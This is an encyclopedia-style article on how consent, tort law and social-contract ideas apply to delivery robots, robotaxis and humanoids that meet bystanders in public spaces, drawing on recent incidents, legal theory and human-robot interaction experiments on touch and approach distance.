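# Consent and social contract models for robots in public spaces

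## Robots in public space and the people who meet them

Consent and social contract models for robots in public spaces are attempts to work out what a robot may do around people who never agreed to deal with it, and how engineers or lawmakers could build the answer into the machine or the rules that govern it. The subject draws on robotics, political philosophy and moral philosophy, where consent means roughly a person's permission for something that would otherwise wrong them. It has become practical because delivery robots, driverless taxis and a few humanoids now share the street with people who aren't using them.

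All of these machines are embodied agents, meaning AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a body. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, add that such systems learn through perception and action. That definition is narrower than this subject needs, because robots with fixed software take up pavement too. Many delivery robots have human supervisors who watch remotely and step in when something goes wrong, but these robots still count as embodied agents because the software does most of the steering.

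A user of such a robot is someone who has asked for its service or handles it as part of that service, such as the customer who orders a meal, the cook who loads it or the passenger in a driverless taxi. The operator is the company or person that deploys the robot and answers for it. In everyday speech, "operator" can also mean the person controlling the robot. On 5 March 2026, a humanoid robot frightened a woman in her seventies on a street in Macau. Police said the robot belonged to a tutoring centre and that an employee was operating it for a promotion, according to Lusa's *Macau* (2026). Under the definition used here, the tutoring centre is the operator, and the employee acted for it.

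A bystander, or passer-by, is a person within a robot's physical or sensory reach who neither uses nor operates it. Sensory reach is included because a camera can pick up someone across the road whom the robot will never come near. The role depends on the machine and the moment, so a customer waiting for one robot is a bystander to the next one that rolls past. Bystanders may also interact with a robot. In Los Angeles, a man set a toppled delivery robot back on its wheels, and a pedestrian who came along later kicked it. Both were bystanders.

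In *Make Room for Robots*, Moe and Andrews, two planning researchers at Rutgers University, say the difficulty begins when robots move from consenting individuals to strangers. A patient can agree to use an exoskeleton, but nobody has a comparable agreement with the people a robot meets on a pavement.

### What is on the streets in late 2026

Delivery robots are the robots a pedestrian is most likely to meet up close. In The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first*, the analyst Dan Ives estimates that the United States has roughly 5,000 of them and expects 8,000 within three years. Coco Robotics has about 1,000 robots and wants 10,000, while its rival Serve Robotics reports having built more than 2,000, according to HuffPost Greece's *Διανομή φαγητού με... ρομπότ στο Λος Άντζελες*. Coco's target alone exceeds Ives's forecast, perhaps because he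 is cautious, Coco is optimistic, or many of the new robots will go abroad. TechRadar's *Deliveroo says its first robot deliveries will hit 5 UK cities soon* reports that the delivery company Deliveroo planned to start using Coco's robots in London's Canary Wharf in October 2026, followed by Leeds, Nottingham and two other places.

Driverless cars are about as numerous in the United States but cover far more ground. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates in 15 American cities and gave 15 million rides in 2025, as Hong reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). It has about 4,000 vehicles. *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*, a UA.News article citing the news site Semafor, attributes the 20,000 target to people familiar with the company's plans.

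Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites the state regulator's count of 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. Nearly half the miles had no passenger aboard, so there is a roughly even chance that a Waymo at a pedestrian crossing has nobody in it, neither a passenger nor a driver with whom pedestrians could make eye contact. Outside the United States, cars from the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter. Baidu (2026) says the service covers 30 cities worldwide, though in some, including London, the cars are still being tested.

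Humanoids are much rarer, and a worldwide count of those on public streets is hard to find. The clearest case of regular street work is in Hangzhou, eastern China, which put 15 of them on traffic duty in May, according to Popa's *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (2026). Some of these are humanoid only in a loose sense. The T2 model in Reuters' *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms and swings its arms in time with the traffic lights, but it moves on wheels.

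Even a small squad of robots meets many people. LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026) cites city police data according to which the robots dissuaded drivers and pedestrians from more than 230,000 traffic offences between 1 May and the second half of September, or about 1,600 a day. Prevented offences are hard to count, but the number gives an idea of how many people the robots have addressed unprompted.

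### What a robot does to a bystander

"Meeting a robot" covers several different acts, and a person might reasonably mind one of them and not another.

- It takes up space. By mid-April 2026 more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause Chicago's delivery-robot programme, and Moe and Andrews note that over a quarter of them also sent in incident reports, some about robots in the way of wheelchairs and pushchairs. People who sign a petition are not a sample of the city, so the reports establish that such things happen without telling anyone how often.
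- It approaches. Pedestrians in Chicago described a machine coming at them with its headlights on, and said they got out of its way by instinct. In Macau the robot never touched the woman and she had no injury, according to AFP's *Bot startles woman* (2026), yet she spent a short time in hospital. The police later told the man in charge of the robot to avoid causing "danger or alarm" to passers-by, as CBS News reported. That is a wider duty than keeping the robot from hitting anyone.
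- It touches. In May a delivery robot from the company Avride bumped into a woman on a Philadelphia pavement, and she then had a frustrating time trying to report it, according to PhillyVoice's *More food delivery robots — now from Grubhub — will start taking orders* (2026). Avride's robots weigh about 150 pounds (68 kilograms). With cars, touching means a crash, and here the record looks good: Waymo (2026) calculates that its cars had 93% fewer injury-causing crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had. The analysis is the company's own and covers five metropolitan areas.
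- It speaks. The Hangzhou robots warn e-bike riders who have no helmet and remind pedestrians how to cross.
- It records. Local officials in American cities told reporters that residents feel watched by the delivery robots. A robot differs from a fixed security camera, as Perlo and colleagues point out, in that it moves about and carries many kinds of sensor, so it can gather data on people who never gave informed consent in places a mounted camera would not reach.

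People can notice and react when a robot bumps into them or speaks to them, but its camera can film them without their knowledge. Complaints about safety and consent are also separate, though people tend to conflate them. Waymo's crash figures concern safety, and a vehicle can be safer than the human driver it replaces while still affecting people without their consent.

### Conventions, norms, laws and the social contract

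People already have rules for sharing a street, and the rules differ in what happens to someone who breaks them. A convention is a way of doing things that each person follows because the others do, like passing on the right in a corridor. Breaking it can lead to an awkward shuffle or a collision, but no further punishment, and nobody would be worse off if everyone switched to the left. A social norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a setting, backed by disapproval or other sanctions. Someone who refuses to make way for a person on crutches gets a glare or a sharp word, and perhaps a bad reputation. A law is a rule that a state makes and enforces through sanctions such as fines, claims for damages, the loss of a licence or, ultimately, force. A convention can also become law. Keeping to one side of the road works even where no law requires it, but most countries now require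 it.

A robot disturbs this arrangement because the milder sanctions, such as a glare, don't affect it. People who disapprove have to reach the operator through a complaint, a petition or a call to a councillor, and the trouble that the woman in Philadelphia had in reporting a bump suggests how badly that can work. Some people may kick or tip over delivery robots because they have no better way to show disapproval. Eunisses Hernandez, a Los Angeles councillor, interprets it this way, although the hope of online fame clearly plays a part too.

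Laws bind robot operators more directly than social norms do. Pennsylvania classes delivery robots as pedestrians, lets them travel on the pavement at up to 12 miles an hour, which is closer to cycling speed than walking speed, and requires them to yield to people and cyclists. The International Organization for Standardization's draft ISO 4448 series of technical standards covers how pavement robots should behave and signal to people nearby. Moe and Andrews say that such drafts include rules for standing aside and for keeping a "shy distance" from humans. The drafts have no legal force in the United States by themselves, but a city could make them binding by including them in permit conditions.

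A social contract is an agreement, real or imagined, in which the members of a group accept common rules, each giving up some freedom on condition that the others do the same. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau used the idea to explain why people should obey a government they never personally chose. It also fits the pavement, where walkers give up the freedom to barge into others in return for not being barged into. Hardly anyone has explicitly agreed to such a contract, and philosophers have answered either that people agree through their conduct or that they would agree if offered fair terms. A robot has nothing to give up or gain, so the other party to the contract has to be its operator, which raises the question of what the operator offers in return. Coco's robots do send data on pavement hazards to a navigation app for blind pedestrians, but most of the benefit goes to customers and companies,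 while the people who make room for the robots benefit only incidentally.

### The narrow pavement

In a hypothetical example, the narrow-pavement case, a delivery robot with cameras is carrying dinner to a customer a few streets away, who has paid and is waiting. The pavement narrows between a wall and a row of parked cars until the robot and a wheelchair cannot pass each other. A walker, a wheelchair user and a child are coming the other way. Nobody asked them whether the robot could come through here or film them.

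The walker, the wheelchair user and the child are in different positions. The walker can squeeze between two parked cars and lose only a second or two, and the behaviour of the Chicago pedestrians suggests that most walkers will do so without making any decision. The wheelchair user cannot do that, and the nearest dropped kerb may be a long way back. The child might be frightened, or might run up and grab the robot, and is too young for a "yes" to count as much as an adult's. The customer did agree to a robot delivery, and has a small but real interest in a hot meal.

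People on foot can usually settle who gives way in a moment, through eye contact and small body movements. The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* starts from this observation. Robots currently lack these ways of communicating, so designers have defaulted to a simple rule that the robot always gives way to people, except when it is crossing a road as a pedestrian would.

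The default that robots give way to people is harder to apply on a narrow pavement. A spokesperson for Avride says that in most cases its robots stop and wait if someone approaches or interferes. A walker can get past a robot stopped in the gap, but it blocks a wheelchair user, and to give way it would have to back out of the passage, perhaps with other people behind it. Cautious stopping caused a larger problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights and Waymo's cars paused to get confirmation from remote staff. The nearly 1,600 stoppages blocked intersections and held up first responders. It is also not obvious that a robot should be the one to wait when it is carrying emergency medicine instead of dinner, as in one of the World Economic Forum article's examples.

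The robot may not have needed permission to roll along a public pavement, any more than a person needs it to walk there. It surely would have needed permission to push the child aside. It is harder to say whether it needed permission to film three faces, or to come so close that the wheelchair user had to reverse, and people who agree about the child may well disagree about these.

Another question is what the robot should do now. It has a couple of seconds and cannot hold a conversation with three strangers, one of them a child. Whatever its operator should have arranged beforehand, the software still has to choose how to move, including whether to stop.

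If nobody could ask the three people for consent on the spot, perhaps someone could have given it for them beforehand. The customer accepted an app's terms, but only on the customer's own behalf. The operator has too large a stake in the answer to decide for them. A parent might consent for the child, but not for the other two. That leaves the public bodies that issue permits and bans, or the residents themselves, who in one Chicago ward voted overwhelmingly against letting delivery robots onto more streets. But not everyone who walks through a ward votes there, and the wheelchair user may live across town.

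## What consent is and the forms it takes

Consent is permission for something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. It waives a claim, which is a right that other people have a duty to respect. A homeowner has a claim that strangers stay out of her kitchen, and when she invites one in for the evening, she waives that claim only for that guest and that evening. In often-quoted examples from *The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 1996), consent turns a trespass into a dinner party and a battery (the legal name for unlawful touching) into a handshake.

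Hurd compares the power to consent with the power to promise. Someone who promises takes on a new duty, whereas someone who consents releases another person from an existing one. Philosophers usually explain the power to consent by appealing to autonomy, the idea that each person should decide who may touch their body or use their things. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, calls this the Gate Opener account.

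A person can normally waive only their own claims. A man who waves a delivery robot past him gives up his own complaint, but the wheelchair user behind him can still object. An act can also be permissible without consent. Bolinger points out in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* that it may be all right to take someone's mug without asking if a life depends on it. The owner has not consented, but the emergency justifies taking the mug, and presumably would even if the owner said no.

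### What makes consent valid

A person can say "yes" without waiving anything. Writers on consent disagree about the details, but they generally require that the person has the capacity to decide, decides freely and with the relevant information, agrees to the specific act, and can change their mind.

The capacity to consent is a problem for robots on pavements because they may meet anyone there. *When Exceptions Are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) applies the law of consent to robots and reports that children, intoxicated people and people with mental disorders lack this capacity. That rule is too blunt for everyday contact, since a ten-year-old can surely decide whether to shake a robot's hand. Hurd proposes a more exact test, that people can consent under the same conditions in which others could fairly blame them. Youth, insanity, involuntary intoxication or extreme provocation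 can remove both blameworthiness and the capacity to consent. Hurd expects resistance because people are tempted to demand more of someone who gives up a right than of someone who violates one. If the test is correct, a teenager whom others can fairly blame for kicking over a delivery robot can also consent to let it bump his foot.

When a person lacks the capacity to consent, someone with legal authority, such as a parent, can sometimes consent for them. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often consult, calls this "substitute" consent.

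Consent must be free of coercion, but it needn't be enthusiastic. Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, imagines a host who invites a dull acquaintance to dinner out of obligation, hoping he will decline. If the acquaintance comes, he is a guest and not a trespasser, because nobody forced the host to invite him.

The person also has to know what they are agreeing to, although they needn't know the law. A footballer who wrongly thinks he can sue over an ordinary tackle has still consented to it. Simons compares two fairground rides on which scary creatures lunge at the customers. If the owner describes the ride honestly, a customer who gets upset has no case. If the owner advertises a quiet trip down a river, the same lunge is an assault, even though the surprise would make some customers enjoy it more. A passer-by who poses with a humanoid at a shop opening is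 in much the same position as the river customers if she doesn't know that the shop will use the robot's footage of her face in an advertisement.

The scope of consent can be hard to determine because people rarely state it. In an example from Sarathy and colleagues, the head waiter of an expensive restaurant walks up to a guest and asks "May I?", the guest holds out his arms, and the waiter takes his coat, though neither has mentioned a coat. Patting the guest down would exceed that permission, but the same gesture at airport security might well permit a search. People can also attach conditions to their consent. For example, a pedestrian might let a robot pass only if it slows down.

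Finally, a person can withdraw consent at any time, and the act must then stop. For a robot, this is partly a design problem. A robot helping someone out of a coat can let go, but one halfway along a narrow passage can't undo the encounter by stopping, and footage it has already recorded is even harder to take back.

### State of mind or communication

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who is willing but hasn't shown it has consented. On the mental view, consent is only a state of mind. *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (Alexander, Hurd and Westen, 2016) accepts that a promise must reach the other person before it binds, but denies that this is true of consent. As *Defective Normative Powers* (2022) explains their view, the permission exists before anyone mentions it, and mentioning it only lets the other person adjust.

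Simons thinks that American tort law, under which people sue each other for wrongs, follows the mental view. He tests it with an example in which Harry, an escape artist, announces that anyone may punch him in the stomach at a certain time and place. Penn, an envious magician who knows nothing of the announcement, comes by then and punches him. On the mental view, Penn has not wronged Harry, although he deserves blame for what he thought he was doing. Simons is less comfortable with the case of a surgeon who removes a patient's tonsils without asking, when the patient turns out to have wanted them removed. If private willingness were always enough, surgeons would have less reason to ask, and the same worry applies to companies with robots on the street.

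*Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* (Dougherty, 2019) defends the behavioural view, on which consent always requires some public behaviour. The person has to communicate the permission when the stakes are high, but public behaviour short of communication is enough when they are low. Alexander and his co-authors had raised the case of Jane, who asks Ken to invite Jim to her party. Ken tells Jim that he is not welcome, and Jim comes anyway. Dougherty can accept that Jim has permission, because Jane acted publicly to give it, even though her message never reached him.

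Alexander and colleagues object that, on Dougherty's view, a person who acts on a correct guess that someone is willing is as guilty as a person who knowingly acts against someone's will. Dougherty replies that both act impermissibly but that knowingly acting against someone's will is far worse, much as murder is far worse than theft though both are forbidden. The reply answers the objection, but it doesn't show that acting on a correct guess is wrong, and Dougherty admits that intuitions about such cases differ.

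On the mental view, consent is a state of mind, so a robot can only infer it from signs that its cameras and microphones detect. If a fleet met 10,000 people a day and wrongly inferred consent in 1% of encounters, each time doing something that needs permission, its operator would wrong 100 people a day. This would be true even if the software were as good as anyone could make it.

On the behavioural view, what a robot's camera records can be part of the consent itself. Most versions also require that the person meant it, and Bolinger argues that this requirement brings the uncertainty back. Her example is a surgeon, Beth, whose patient Arnold asks for an optional operation. If operating would wrong Arnold unless he inwardly agrees, Beth can never be sure that she may operate, however clearly he speaks, and a conscientious surgeon might refuse. Bolinger proposes treating clear communication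 as sufficient, as people already do with promises, provided that it is public knowledge in the community that the behaviour signals consent and that people can avoid the behaviour without undue burden.

Under these conditions, most of what a delivery robot's camera picks up does not count as consent. People have to use the pavement to get to work, so walking there is too hard to avoid, and hardly anyone has heard of a rule that standing still means "come closer". Bolinger adds that a large and mixed community shares fewer signals than a small one, and the people on a city street are very mixed. A spoken "go ahead" probably meets the conditions. Bolinger requires the actor to get better evidence when it is easy to get and a mistake would be serious for the person, so a robot with a loudspeaker should ask before it takes someone's arm.

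In one of her cases, a nurse hands a doctor a consent form that appears to be signed by the patient, but there has been a mix-up and the patient never signed it. The doctor is blameless but still owes the patient compensation. By the same reasoning, an operator whose software mistakenly detects a wave would owe something to the person who didn't wave, even if the software was usually reliable.

### Where the consent boundary runs

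The consent boundary separates what a robot may do to a person without permission from what it may do only with permission. Its position depends on which claims people have, and claims over the body are the strictest. English judges hold that any touching, however slight, may amount to battery, a principle that a court restated in *Kevin Marland v Director of Public Prosecutions* (The National Archives). Assault doesn't require contact. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, making someone reasonably expect immediate force is enough, so a person who steers a humanoid at a pedestrian to make her jump may commit assault.

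People also have claims over their belongings, their freedom to move and, more controversially, information about themselves. Everyday acts by robots relate to these claims roughly as follows.

| Claim over | Needs no permission | Needs permission |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Passing at a normal distance | Taking someone's arm to steer them |
| Property | Rolling past a parked bicycle | Moving the bicycle out of the way |
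| Movement | Making someone wait a few seconds | Shutting someone in a lift |
| Information | Detecting a person in order to stop | Disputed, for example keeping footage of a face |

The wheelchair user on the narrow pavement falls between the two entries for movement. The robot hasn't confined a person who can reverse, so a claim of false imprisonment would probably fail, but reversing to the last dropped kerb takes much longer than a few seconds.

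The slightest touch can be battery, but passengers on a packed train don't commit it every time they bump into each other. Courts used to explain this by saying that people who go out in public impliedly consent to some jostling. In a 1984 case about a police officer who took hold of a woman without the power to detain her, Lord Justice Goff preferred a general exception for contact that people accept in daily life. His test, quoted in LawTeacher's *Collins v Wilcock*, is whether the contact went beyond generally acceptable standards of conduct.

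Goff's version is more convincing, because many people have little choice about being in public. The legal scholar Hershovitz, whom Simons quotes, notes that some people are homeless and that hardly anyone could live as a hermit. He concludes that custom alone, not consent, makes everyday contact in public acceptable. Simons thinks this goes a little too far, since someone who boards a bus knows that other passengers may brush against them. Simons's point is fair for buses, which people can sometimes avoid, but it hardly applies to the pavement outside their own front door.

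If custom makes jostling allowable, that custom doesn't automatically extend to robots. People accept a bump from a stranger's shoulder partly because it is soft and because everyone in the crowd has the same difficulty avoiding contact. The custom probably doesn't cover a 68-kilogram machine like the one that bumped into a woman in Philadelphia. An accidental bump is not normally battery, which requires intent or recklessness, but the victim may be able to sue for negligence. A custom may develop as people get used to the robots, but people can get used to something without agreeing to it.

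Custom can also make consent necessary partway through a harmless act. Sarathy and colleagues describe two people studying at a library table for two. One of them pushes several textbooks towards the other side, and he needs permission only once the books cross an imaginary line halfway along the table. Neither person owns the table, so the line comes from a norm that people who share a workspace divide it fairly.

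A pavement has no agreed midline, and splitting a narrow one equally wouldn't help a wheelchair user who briefly needs nearly all of the space. Taking turns is the fair way to share it, but people could still disagree about who should go first.

A person's role also affects what they may do without asking. In another companion case to the library table, a hospital cleaner clears a patient's room after visitors have left. The cleaner may throw out the empty takeaway boxes without asking but should probably leave the greeting cards, even though both belong to the patient. A delivery robot has a role of this kind towards the customer who ordered dinner but not towards the people it passes, so its job gives it no special permission to affect those people.

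Sarathy and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that robots need consent or some other justification for behaviour that people don't like. But dislike is a poor guide to whether people have a legitimate claim against that behaviour. Someone can hate the look of delivery robots without having a right to keep them out of sight, and people may have a legitimate complaint about a camera they never notice.

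### Five forms of consent

Sarathy and colleagues sort consent into forms taken from the law of intentional torts, which are deliberate wrongs for which the victim can sue. Their scheme, much of which comes from Simons, is meant to help designers with small questions, such as when a robot waiter may take a plate. They don't propose giving robots any legal status. Part of their motivation was a gap in earlier experiments, which had found that people prefer robots to approach them from the front. But a person might be very glad if a robot came from behind to push them out of the path of a car.

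Actual consent is a person's real willingness to permit an act. It is express when the person puts it into words, as when a diner tells a waiter "You may take my plate". It is inferred when the person's conduct shows it, as when someone holds out a glass and asks the waiter to bring some water. A pedestrian who tells a delivery robot to go ahead gives express consent to its passing. A pedestrian who stops, looks at the robot and waves it through has very probably given inferred consent, but only to its passing.

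Consent is apparent when the person is not willing but the actor reasonably believes that they are. For example, a nurse takes the blood pressure of a patient who has never been to a doctor and is averse to physical contact, which the nurse has no way of knowing. Simons uses an imaginary truth serum to distinguish this from inferred consent. If the patient would say under the serum that she had been willing, she actually consented; otherwise, her consent was only apparent. In that case the patient has still been wronged, but the nurse isn't at fault.

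A robot could make the same sort of mistake with a man who raises his arm to hail a taxi. The software classifies the gesture as a wave, and the robot squeezes past his legs. A court could hardly ask what the robot reasonably believed, so it would have to ask how often the software made this mistake and whether the operator knew. According to Simons, most American courts let people rely on custom as well as on the other person's conduct, which is why someone can shake a stranger's hand at a business meeting without risking a lawsuit. An operator might want to argue from custom too, but there are not yet many customs about robots.

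Presumed consent is further from the person's will. The actor knows that the person hasn't consented but reasonably believes that they would if asked. Sarathy and colleagues give the example of someone who taps a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions. The actor also needs a justification for going ahead, such as that the contact is minor and customary. Simons points out that without this requirement, doctors could treat patients according to what most patients want, even when the patient was awake and able to answer. A humanoid that taps a pedestrian's sleeve because she has dropped her purse could perhaps rely on presumed consent, but not if calling out would have worked as well.

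The philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that hypothetical consent, the "yes" someone would have given, is consent at all. Simons disagrees, at least for tort law, and follows the philosopher David Enoch in asking whether hypothetical consent can serve the purposes for which real consent matters. It seems to in the purse case, because it depends on what this particular woman would want and lapses once there is reason to think she would object. Political philosophers have also used hypothetical consent to justify governments, where it is harder to check whether a particular person would object.

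Constructive consent, also called implied-in-law consent, applies even when the person says no. For example, a driver reaches the scene of an accident, and a police officer orders him to wait and, for safety reasons, refuses his demand to turn round and leave. On this theory, the driver can't sue for false imprisonment because a reasonable person would have agreed to wait. The robot equivalent might be a hospital delivery robot that edges into a crowded lift and brushes against a visitor who has just told it to keep away.

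Sarathy and colleagues added reluctant consent themselves, because legal defences do not depend on how willingly a person consents. For example, a taxi driver takes an unusual route through a part of town that his passenger associates with a past trauma. She says nothing, though she may look away from the window or close her eyes. The driver might be able to claim apparent consent, but they think he should notice her discomfort and consider another route.

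This is good advice, but reluctant consent doesn't work well as a separate form. The passenger may be willing but unhappy about it, like the host with the dull guest, and so have consented, or she may be unwilling but silent, and so not have consented. A robot that sees the wheelchair user sigh and back up can't tell which case applies. Bolinger's condition about costs suggests that backing up isn't a signal of consent at all, since the only alternative was to stay stuck.

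### Refusals and rescues

Constructive consent is hard to see as consent. The power to waive a claim is valuable because its holder can also decline to use it, but the officer may keep the driver waiting whatever the driver decides. Simons saw the difficulty early. His draft, which drew on a 2017 version of the Restatement, kept the category but required that the intrusion be trivial, that a reasonable person would have to accept it, and that the benefits of not asking substantially outweigh it. In his main example, Tony gets on a crowded bus and shouts that nobody may touch him, but another passenger squeezes past him anyway. Even so, Simons conceded that the category "sits uneasily" with the others.

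By 2019 the American Law Institute had a new draft that advised courts not to use constructive consent. If someone should escape liability despite the other person's refusal, the draft recommends that courts name the real reason, such as self-defence or necessity. For minor contact like the squeeze past Tony, the reason is that the contact is clearly socially justifiable, and the draft adds that the victim doesn't consent in any genuine sense. The Institute approved the Restatement in May 2021, according to *A Negligence Claim for Rape*. Simons now wants to abandon constructive consent entirely, according to the abstract of a new article that LexBlog (2026) posted in July. Anyone building on the robot typology today should probably leave constructive consent out as well.

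Dropping the word "consent" changes what an operator has to prove. If the hospital says that the visitor in the lift consented, she has to explain why her refusal should count. If it says that the robot was carrying urgent medicine, the hospital has to show that the medicine was urgent and that the robot couldn't have waited for the next lift. The hospital can provide that evidence much more easily than the visitor can.

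Presumed consent is easier to defend, but the main example of it has a problem. In it, a child runs after his ball into traffic, and someone nearby pushes him out of the way, breaking his arm. Sarathy and colleagues hold that the rescuer can presume the child's consent, but also that children lack the capacity to consent. If they do, the child's "yes" wouldn't have been valid even if there had been time to ask, so a presumed "yes" can hardly be valid either.

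In a very similar case from Simons, the person in the road has stopped to read a text message from a potential employer and is presumably an adult, so the problem doesn't arise. With the child, one could presume a parent's consent instead. The emergency rule in Simons's draft allows this, because it applies when there is no time to ask either the person or anyone with the power to consent for them. But the child himself might well have refused, since he wanted his ball, and nobody would want the rescuer to stand back because the parents might have refused.

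An adult's refusal is different. Simons argues that a doctor commits battery by giving an unconscious patient a blood transfusion if the doctor knows the patient has signed a form refusing transfusions, even if the patient refused only out of a fear of needles. The child's safety justifies pushing him, and his likely answer matters little. The American Law Institute partly recognises this by listing the emergency doctrine separately from presumed consent, although it still classes both as legally effective consent.

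A robot near a road would therefore need different grounds for intervening with different people. For a competent adult, it should act on what that adult would probably want, and any sign of refusal counts against acting. For a small child, the decision should depend on the size of the danger, which has to be large because a robot that misjudges the traffic may break the child's arm needlessly. The child on the narrow pavement is in no such danger. If she grabs hold of the robot, pushing her away would not be a rescue, and the robot may do little more than stop.

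## How a robot could represent and check consent

Sarathy and colleagues use "cue" for any outward sign from which a robot might infer consent or refusal, and they distinguish five kinds. A granting cue gives permission, and a denying cue refuses it. A withholding cue postpones the answer, as when a diner holds out a palm and tells a waiter with a bottle "not yet". A revoking cue takes back permission given earlier. A conditional cue attaches terms to permission, as when the diner will accept more wine only if it is a 1991 Argentinian Malbec.

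The same word can be a different cue depending on what came before it. "No" is a denial if a robot waiter has just offered the wine, but it revokes permission if the diner had already accepted. The robot has to remember the exchange to work out which act the cue refers to. It also has to keep track of objects. Someone who walks away from a nearly empty glass at a bar has probably finished, but if his bag is still on the chair, he is probably coming back, and the robot shouldn't clear the glass.

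To turn cues into actions, Sarathy and colleagues suggest rules of the form "if this cue, then this behaviour is appropriate". The software applies them by modus ponens, which infers "B" from "if A then B" and "A". One rule might let a robot waiter take a plate when the diner has put down her knife and fork and leaned back. If the robot keeps taking plates too early, an engineer can find the rule responsible and change it. But people often make exceptions. If the diner picks up her fork again as the robot reaches for the plate, the robot will still take the plate unless somebody has written a rule for that case. Sarathy and colleagues also want cues to be able to interrupt behaviour that normally runs automatically, so that a raised hand stops an approaching robot.

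The software can detect a cue that isn't there, miss a real one, or link a real one to the wrong act or person. Because real cues are rare, even a low rate of false detections can make many of the robot's apparent permissions false. Suppose that 5% of the people a delivery robot meets wave it through, and that its software detects 95% of these waves but also wrongly detects a wave from 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, it would correctly detect about 48 waves and wrongly detect about 48 more, so half of its apparent permissions would be false.

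The software should require much stronger evidence for a "yes" than for a "no", because missing a "yes" delays the customer's dinner by a few seconds, whereas the person who refused suffers the consequences of a missed "no".

### Warning people and asking them

A robot could avoid some of this guesswork by asking. Controlled comparisons of robots that ask with robots that don't are hard to find, although Sarathy and colleagues urged experimenters in 2019 to vary consent directly. The closest early experiment, *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2013), tested a warning. A robot called Cody wiped the forearms of 56 people with a towel-covered hand as each lay in a hospital bed. The participants knew that Cody would mimic nursing tasks but not that it would touch them. Cody spoke to half of them before the touch and to the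 other half afterwards. Within each half, it told 14 people that the touch was for cleaning and 14 that it was for comfort.

People who heard the robot speak before it touched them reported more arousal and a stronger preference not to have been touched, although only the difference in arousal remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Chen and colleagues had expected the warning to help. They suggest that the voice may have startled people and that the arm's approach, which took about seven seconds, may have been warning enough. The apparent purpose of the touch, comfort or cleaning, also mattered. Ten people in the comfort groups would have preferred no touch, compared with one in the cleaning groups. All 56 participants let the robot touch them a second time.

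This is weaker evidence against warnings than it looks. In the comfort groups, the supposed warning didn't mention touching. The robot said "Everything will be all right, you are doing well" and promised that the doctor would come soon. In the cleaning groups, the robot did announce "I am going to rub your arm", but it didn't wait for an answer.

Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022), in *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, also found that the purpose of a touch matters. They showed 163 people online videos of a robot with a patient. Viewers whose videos included touching rated the touch 7.32 out of 9 for appropriateness when the robot was taking the patient's temperature and 4.50 when it was comforting him. But in the temperature video the robot explained what it was about to do and asked the patient to hold out his arm, whereas in the comforting video it patted him without asking, so some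 of the difference may come from the asking.

Between humans, giving people a choice does seem to help. *May I touch you?* (LMU Munich, 2024) describes experiments in which a researcher gently stroked participants on the arm, sometimes after letting them choose where. When participants had a choice, they found the same touch more pleasant, and their pupils showed higher arousal as they waited for it. The arousal that Chen and colleagues measured therefore wasn't necessarily a sign of distress.

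Choosing between a blue and a white glove had the same effect, even though it gave people no say over the touch itself. Ophelia Deroy, one of the lead researchers, warns that marketers can use such choices to trick people. A robot operator could do the same by asking a passer-by which greeting she would like while giving her no way to refuse the encounter. She might enjoy the encounter more because of the choice, but she wouldn't have consented to it.

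Asking also achieves little if people misunderstand the question. *Mirror Skin* (Wagmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested in virtual reality whether 12 people could tell if a humanoid robot was about to touch them or inviting them to touch it, and where. When the robot used gestures and gaze, they were right 81.9% of the time and took 5.1 seconds on average. When the part of the robot that would make contact displayed a live image of the person's own arm or hand, accuracy rose to 96.9% and response time fell to 2.3 seconds with the robot standing still, or 94.1% and 2.9 seconds with it moving as well.

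When the robot used only gestures and gaze, people misread almost one signal in five. Someone who misreads a gesture and nods has agreed to a different touch from the one the robot intends. The participants had also practised with each kind of signal, which a pedestrian would not have done.

People in the *Mirror Skin* experiment understood invitations better than announcements that the robot would touch them. In one condition of *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026), a humanoid offers its arm to an older person with the invitation "Please put your arm on mine" and sets off only once the person has done so. The robot doesn't touch someone who freezes or doesn't hear, so silence counts as a "no". This second experiment compared holding hands, linking arms, resting a forearm on the robot's arm and walking without contact, but the robot never took someone's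 arm uninvited.

People can also say "no" after a robot has started to act. In *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026), a small humanoid walked towards 41 seated people, who could press a mouse button to stop it when it came as close as they found comfortable. They stopped it 31 to 36 centimetres farther away when its arms were stretched out in front than when its arms hung at its sides. The outstretched arms reached 45 centimetres ahead of its body, so people may have been judging the distance to its hands rather than to its body.

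From the same data, Gao and colleagues estimated how many people would already have stopped the robot at a given distance. At 1.10 metres, it was about 36% with the arms out and 8% with the arms down. Their main boundary is the distance at which 80% of people would not yet have pressed the button, which is 88 centimetres with the arms down and 147 with them out. This is useful for planning a robot's movements, but one person in five would have wanted it to stop sooner. Because the boundary is based on what most people tolerate, it doesn't show what the person in front of the robot has agreed to, and pedestrians have no button to press if they want it to stop.

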